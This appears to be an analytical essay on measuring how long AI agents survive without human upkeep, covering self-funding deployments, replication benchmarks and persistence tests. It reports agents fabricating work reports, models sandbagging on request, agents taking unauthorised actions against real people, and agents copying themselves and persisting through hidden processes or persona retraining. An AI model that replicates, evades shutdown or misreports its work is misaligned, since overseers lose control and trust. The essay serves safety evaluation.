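These records mix three kinds of help. Necessary help fixes a problem that would otherwise have permanently stopped the agent or kept it from doing its job. Only the need for this kind of help shortens an agent's unattended lifetime. Convenient help saves time on work the agent could have done alone. Protective help is a step people keep for themselves to prevent harm, such as approving emails from AI Village's agents or reviewing Luna's decision to dismiss someone.

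Human funding was clearly necessary in all the deployments that lost money. People also had to repair Luna's checkout tool, at least while Luna couldn't change it. The OpenClaw upgrade is harder to classify. Some of the Bau Lab's agents could probably have installed it with the access they had, but OpenClaw's developers had to write it first. An agent that uses other people's software depends on those people even if it never contacts them. Human help with reinstalling Ash's email was perhaps only convenient, since the agents had saved notes on how to do it.

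A human safeguard can hide an agent's need for correction. The person who approved purchases for the vending machines was there as a precaution, and an agent that never made bad purchases would have lost nothing without one. But that person also stopped the sale of the $5 MacBooks. If Andon removed the safeguard, the agent's mistakes would turn into losses, and the business might run out of money. The share of requests that people reject, and how much each would probably have cost the business, would therefore be a better measure of the agent's need for human help than the number of approvals.

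The surest way to learn whether agents need a kind of help is to withdraw it. When AI Village closed its chat to viewers, the agents kept making progress on their goals, so much of the viewers' help was probably no longer necessary. The late refunds at Andon's shop were an accidental test of the same kind, and the managing agent handled them badly within half an hour.

### Agents that pay their own way

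An agent that funded itself for months would be much stronger evidence of independence, because its owner would have less reason to keep looking after it. Most of the deployments here were far from funding themselves. AI Village's agents made about $200 from merchandise in 2025, enough to cover about 15 hours of the Village's computing bill in 2026. By mid-May 2026, the café had made $5,700 in sales in its first month and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, partly on setup. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who found in September that the shop's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. The shop had therefore lost about $8,000 a month since April, and at that rate the rest would last until about May 2027. The vending machine at Anthropic may have done better, but Petersson gave no profit figure.

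Even a real profit can leave out the cost of upkeep. For example, Qu and colleagues' condition for an agent that covers its own costs doesn't count the owner's time. Suppose an agent earns $500 a month more than its bills, and its owner spends ten hours a month on repairs. At $60 an hour, those repairs are worth $600, so the agent loses $100 a month once the owner's time is counted.

A claim of self-funding therefore needs two checks. Bank or wallet records should show where the money came from, because a transfer from the owner can look like income. If the agent's code is public, its change history should show how often people altered the harness. Most developers keep this history in Git, which records a name and date for each change. If the agent kept earning for a long period and no human name appeared in the history, that would be good evidence that its code needed little repair.

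The names in a change history don't reliably show whether a person or the agent was responsible for a repair. An agent often saves its changes under its owner's account, so its own repairs look like the owner's. A change listed under the agent's name may also be one the owner requested after a person noticed and diagnosed the fault. The history also doesn't show who restarted the server, renewed a token or added money to the account.

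### Why public records undercount upkeep

Agents have little information about the work people do on them. When an engineer restarts a harness or repairs a tool between sessions, the agent may see only that everything works. Luna wrote that no human had approved its orders in advance, and that most of its decisions happened without human input. Five months later, the SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. Andon may have changed the rules in between, or Luna and the reporter may have counted different things. A clerk quoted in IEEE Spectrum said, "It's almost like I'm running the store."

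Agents also report work they didn't do. AI Village reviewed 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did. Many more false claims showed no sign of intent. An agent's list of repairs could contain similar false claims.

Operators leave upkeep out of their accounts for more ordinary reasons. Readers are more interested in a dismissed employee than in a renewed certificate, and a startup that sells autonomous agents has little to gain from publishing its support hours. People outside the project also do much of the upkeep. Andon's records of its staff's time would not include the work of the baristas, wholesalers and police officers who corrected Mona, or of the Google engineers who kept the model running.

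Published accounts also tend to leave out abandoned agents, because someone whose agent stops after a few days usually deletes it without writing about it. Even if most agents need constant attention, the few that run for months with little help will still get the publicity.

AI Village has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, which allows outsiders to check the human upkeep. The staff's messages appear in the group chat, so anyone with the transcripts can count and classify them. Account renewals and repairs outside the agents' working hours would need a separate record.

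### A fair upkeep log

A useful log would have one entry for each fault or human action, including preventive work such as replacing a payment card before it expires. The fault in Luna's checkout tool shows how much a public account can omit:

| Log entry | Luna's account |
|---|---|
| What broke | A checkout tool |
| When, and for how long | Within the shop's first two weeks; duration not stated |
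| Who noticed | Luna |
| What the agent tried before asking for help | Not stated |
| Who fixed it, and how long they worked | Not stated |
| Whether the agent could have fixed it with access | Not stated |
| Whether the fault came back | Not stated |

The log should record both the agent's running hours and calendar days, because a memory leak grows only while the process runs, but a token can expire even while it is stopped.

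With such a log, anyone could estimate an agent's mean unattended lifetime. If agents run for a total of $T$ days and need help $N$ times to keep going, the estimate is $T/N$, assuming a constant failure rate. Ten agents that each ran for 90 days and needed six rescues between them would have an estimated mean lifetime of 150 days. But if one provider outage stopped six agents at once, the log contains only one independent event, which is little evidence of how often outages happen.

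An agent that runs for months without a breakdown may still have a mean lifetime much shorter than the run. If the mean lifetime is $L$, the chance of no breakdown in $T$ days is $e^{-T/L}$, which falls to 5% when $L$ is about a third of $T$. If one agent runs for 90 days without needing help, operators can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its mean lifetime is more than 30 days. To conclude that the mean is more than a year, they would need to run one agent for about three years, or a dozen independent agents for three months each, without a breakdown.

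Operators could also measure the lifetime directly. They would announce in advance a date on which they will stop all upkeep, keep only a spending limit and an off switch after that date, and publish when the agent stopped doing its job.

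## What replication tests measure and what their length leaves out

Replication tests measure whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself without help. They provide some evidence of how an agent would manage without an owner, which public records of agents with owners can't provide. But the tests usually end once the copy is running, so they provide little evidence of how long the copy would last.

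### What the tests score

The best-known official results come from RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its 20 tasks cover skills that an agent would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

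On RepliBench, the top models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble installing themselves on other machines and keeping access to them. Keeping access is the tested skill closest to self-maintenance, but an agent can keep access to a server for months while the software it needs there stops working.

AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and that a real agent would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

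Those scores are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better. But the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) still relies on two studies from 2025. The original RepliBench paper tests many separate skills and counts as weak evidence against autonomous replication, while the study by Pan and colleagues tests fewer but more complete scenarios and counts as weak evidence for it. No agent in either study kept replicating without human help through a realistic series of obstacles.

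According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the security lab Palisade Research demonstrated agents copying themselves from one test computer to another in May 2026, and one agent averaged about 50 minutes per copy.

Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, criticised earlier experiments for often leaving out persistence, and for paying too little attention to practical limits such as the cost of computing. Their own benchmark has five tasks:

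| What the agent has to do | What has to persist |
|---|---|
| Copy its own code into the current folder | Nothing |
| Start a new process on the same machine | Nothing |
| Start a hidden background process | The process, after its parent ends |
| Install a scheduled job | A job that regularly restarts the agent or a harmless script |
| Copy its code to a neighbouring container | Nothing |

Eight models passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. The scheduled job is the most demanding kind of persistence in these tasks, but restarting is a repair that an ordinary supervisor already does well.

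The higher levels of the benchmark's scale cover deeper integration with the operating system and, at the top, software hidden in the hardware. The scale ranks how deeply an agent has embedded itself in a machine, not how long it keeps working. An agent at the top level would still stop when the access key for its rented model expired.

The overall score also rewards speed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, yet both scored 52.76. Raizada and colleagues wanted to measure how efficiently an agent replicates, so speed is relevant, but a copy made quickly may not last long.

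*Persona self-replication experiment*, an online post from April 2026, tested whether a persona could move to different model weights. The experimenters took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and trained GPT-4o to support it. That model then described what a successor should preserve to a helper, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Together the two models produced 50 conversations, which the experimenters used to train an ordinary GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3 70B.

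To test the copies, the original model read pairs of answers and tried to pick its own. It was right 58% of the time against the GPT-4o copy and 52% against the Llama copy, while guessing would give 50%. With only 50 pairs, the 58% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 44% to 71%. Both copies were also given the persona's written instructions. When the GPT-4o copy didn't have them, the original picked its own answer 98% of the time, so much of the likeness still depended on the instructions.

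An agent with access to training might use this method to keep its character when a provider retires its model. The experiment tested how accurate the copying was, but not how long a copy survives, because no copy had to keep running or repair anything.

### What a three-hour run leaves out

The next table compares the chance of meeting various faults during a three-hour replication test with the chance over 90 days, using rates from earlier sections. The row for the model assumes that the provider offers the model for 15 months and that the agent starts at a random point in that period.

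| Fault | Chance in 3 hours | Chance in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| A one-hour access token expires | 100% | 100% |
| A new 90-day token expires | 0% | 100% |
| Any breakdown, at one every 30 days | 0.4% | 95% |
| The provider retires the rented model | 0.03% | 20% |
| A self-hosted accelerator server fails | 0.03% | 19% |
| A Docker installation recipe stops working | 0.006% | 4% |

A short run tests whether the agent can refresh an access token. But researchers normally give the agent new credentials, and the longer-lived ones don't expire before the run ends. Tests that start from a fixed software image also begin with compatible libraries, and almost nothing changes in a few hours.

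Memory has little time to fill up or degrade during a replication test. In AgingBench, many of the losses appeared only over dozens of sessions. SOCK can't detect such losses because the models it tests keep no memory between tasks.

Repeating the test helps only slightly with rare faults. If a fault occurs on average once every 30 days, 100 three-hour runs have a 34% chance of including at least one. The runs may also not be independent. If researchers do them all on the same afternoon with the same model provider and library versions, all 100 runs test the same external conditions.

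Some agents run for longer. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that have worked continuously for tens of hours on a single complex task, although progress often levels off. The paper distinguishes this from long-lived service, in which an agent handles many tasks while users' needs and its own procedures change. A 40-hour programming task can be difficult without requiring the agent to deal with an expired password.

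### How much a clean record proves

The calculation that limits what one clean 90-day run can prove also applies to many short runs. If $n$ independent runs of $t$ hours each all finish without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a constant failure rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{max}} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{nt} \approx \frac{3}{nt}$$

A hundred three-hour runs without a failure add up to 300 hours, so the bound is 3/300, or one failure every 100 hours. An agent that failed that often would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting 30 days. If one of the runs had failed, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the bound would rise to one failure every 63 hours.

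The next table shows how much failure-free running would support stronger claims.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Total running time | Number of three-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime of at least 100 hours | 300 hours | 100 |
| Mean lifetime of at least 30 days | 90 days | 720 |
| Mean lifetime of at least a year | 3 years | 8,760 |
| At least a 90% chance of lasting 90 days | 7 years | About 20,500 |

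Even these large numbers are too optimistic, because they assume a constant failure rate. If the rate depends on the agent's age $a$, the chance of surviving to age $T$ is

$$S(T) = e^{-\int_0^T \lambda(a)\,da}$$

Three-hour runs measure $\lambda(a)$ only for the first three hours. The 8,760 runs in the table add up to three years, but no agent runs for more than three hours. If every agent stopped on day 90 because a token expired, all 8,760 runs would still pass. The runs may also overstate the failure rate in later weeks, because faulty installations tend to fail early.

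A longer test avoids this assumption. If 29 independent agents all last 90 days, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that such an agent has at least a 90% chance of lasting that long, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. The total running time is again about seven years, but it now covers every age up to 90 days. To be independent, the agents would also need separate provider accounts.

### When a short test is enough

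A defender of short tests can reply that they are meant to rule danger out. An agent must complete every step to copy itself, so it can't succeed more often than it completes the hardest step. If models almost never obtain a server, it hardly matters how long they could maintain one. The scores from early 2023 were reassuring for this reason.

This argument is sound if the agent needs the step, the test is no harder than the real task, and the model does its best. For example, an agent that can't pass an identity check may still be able to use its owner's account. AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no models reasoning about doing so without being told.

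Tests also need enough attempts to detect a low success rate. AISI normally repeats each task ten times per model. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, and a real agent may be able to keep trying until it succeeds.

The argument weakens as models start to pass. If a model completes every step 95% of the time, its score on the hardest step shows only that the whole chain succeeds at most 95% of the time, which rules out very little. The copy's mean lifetime could be a day or ten years with the same scores.

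Longer tests could provide a new kind of reassurance if they showed that the best agents always stopped within two weeks without upkeep. A single abandoned agent would then be a temporary problem, but a population might persist if its members copied themselves faster than they stopped. Researchers would therefore have to compare the measured lifetime with how often an agent could copy itself outside the laboratory.

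### Ways to test persistence

Several recent papers call for tests of longer operation. Zhu and Cai want benchmarks to include interruptions, policy changes, expiring credentials, and tasks that the agent should cancel. The score would reflect whether the agent forgets obligations, resumes safely, and asks for new authority when it should. Dou and colleagues say realistic benchmarks for continuing service are underdeveloped. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), one of the newer attempts, tests 20 models in 18 changing environments.

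#### Fault injection

Deliberately breaking parts of an agent's installation, as in the experiment proposed earlier, measures repair coverage directly. If an agent repairs $k$ independent faults without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the share it fails to repair is about $3/k$. Sixty repairs without a miss therefore show, with 95% confidence, that coverage is at least 95%. If a breakdown occurs every 30 days, the mean lifetime is then at least 600 days. Showing the same lifetime by running the agent and waiting would take 1,800 days without a failure.

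The shortcut works only if the injected faults resemble those that occur in practice, in kind and in proportion. Rabanser and colleagues injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults with a probability of 20%, and most models did almost as well as they did without the faults. They say that their faults and other disturbances covered only part of what agents meet in use, and they recommend repeating tests over time to see whether an agent gets worse as the world around it changes.

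#### Simulated clocks

A simulated clock can let a short test reach expiry dates. Tests of business skill already simulate time this way. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a startup for a simulated year, which took hundreds of turns. Only three consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. The events were contracts, difficult clients and a growing payroll, but a similar simulator could include certificates and API changes.

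A test that simulates the passage of time has to control the clock for every service the agent uses. Setting the clock on the agent's computer forward to October doesn't make GitHub expire a real token. It may also make valid certificates look out of date, so connections would fail for a reason that would never arise in real use. Researchers therefore need imitation services, which change only in the ways somebody has programmed.

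Simulated time doesn't fill an agent's memory at the normal rate either. An OpenClaw agent that wakes every 30 minutes wakes 17,520 times a year, while YC-Bench has only hundreds of turns. Agents can also do different amounts of work in a simulated day. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), another business simulation, agents running in Claude Code and Codex took fewer turns per day and did worse.

A quicker alternative is to start with an old installation. Researchers could give the agent a token that expires in two days, libraries from last year and six months of notes. The agent would encounter several slow-developing faults within a week, on real software and with a normal clock. The test would still miss changes that providers have not made yet.

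#### Week-long runs

*Personality Self-Replicators* proposes separate tests of whether an agent can build hosting that is hard to shut down, set itself up on such a service, and create further copies. The essay also suggests measuring whether the agent can keep itself running on the service for about a week, and how often it tends to do so. Separate tests are useful because a person might build the hosting service for profit, and the agent would then need to complete only the easier steps.

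A week-long test can reveal problems such as a schedule that stops after seven days. But assuming a constant failure rate, one week without failures rules out only rates above one every 56 hours. Ten independent weeks without failures would support a mean lifetime of at least 23 days.

#### Reports on each kind of persistence

Zhu and Cai point out that several parts of an agent can each persist without the others: its conversation, its longer-term memories, a task it can resume, a skill it has learned and its authority to act. For example, an agent may still remember a job after losing permission to do it. They ask developers to report how long a system ran, what interrupted it, how it moved its stored state, and how it renewed credentials and deleted memories.

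Such reports could cover far more running time than any laboratory test, since a thousand deployed agents accumulate 19 years of operation in a week. But these agents have owners, so the reports would also have to log any human upkeep. Zhu and Cai also ask for records of human work, along with the number of tasks that agents attempted, abandoned or passed to a person.

### Cost, realism and safety

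| Method | Main strength | Main gap | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Measures repair coverage within days | Faults nobody thought of | Low | Can run in a sealed environment |
| Simulated clock | Includes expiry dates months away | Real services and their changes | Moderate, mostly for building services | Can run in a sealed environment |
| Old installation | Slow faults in real software | Future changes | Low | Partly sealed |
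| Week-long live run | Unplanned faults | Anything slower than a week | Moderate | Needs live monitoring |
| 90-day live run | Most credentials and some outside changes | Yearly events | High | Needs live monitoring for months |
| Reports from deployments | Years of combined running | Agents without owners | Low per agent | Adds little risk |

AI Village's bill of $10,000 a month for about 15 agents suggests that live runs cost roughly $4 to $8 per hour of an agent's work, depending on how many hours a day the agents run. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost about $650 to $1,300 per agent, and the 90-day test with 29 agents would cost between $240,000 and $480,000. Agents that mostly wait for messages would cost much less.

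I would start with fault injection on an old installation, because it takes few resources and measures the share of faults an agent repairs, which matters most for a single agent's lifetime. An agent that repairs only half of ordinary faults doesn't need a 90-day test. If an agent repairs nearly all of them, the remaining doubt is about faults nobody thought to inject, and finding those requires long runs with real services.

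Live runs are also the most dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. If each agent in a 29-agent test carried the same risk as one of those runs, the chance of at least one such incident would be 92%. AISI's agents had a hacking task and some safety filters switched off. Agents doing routine upkeep would have less reason to attack anyone, but they would be online for far longer.

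AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October 1, it was ready to resume most of its evaluations, with monitoring while tests run and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Similar internet limits would make a persistence test less realistic, since an agent that can reach only approved websites can't look for another host or model provider.

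A persistence test also needs a way to stop an agent that is good at keeping itself running. Researchers can own the server, put a fixed sum on a prepaid card and keep the power to revoke the model key. Somebody would have to watch the agents for all 90 days, but the run would still count as unattended if that person only watched and repaired nothing.
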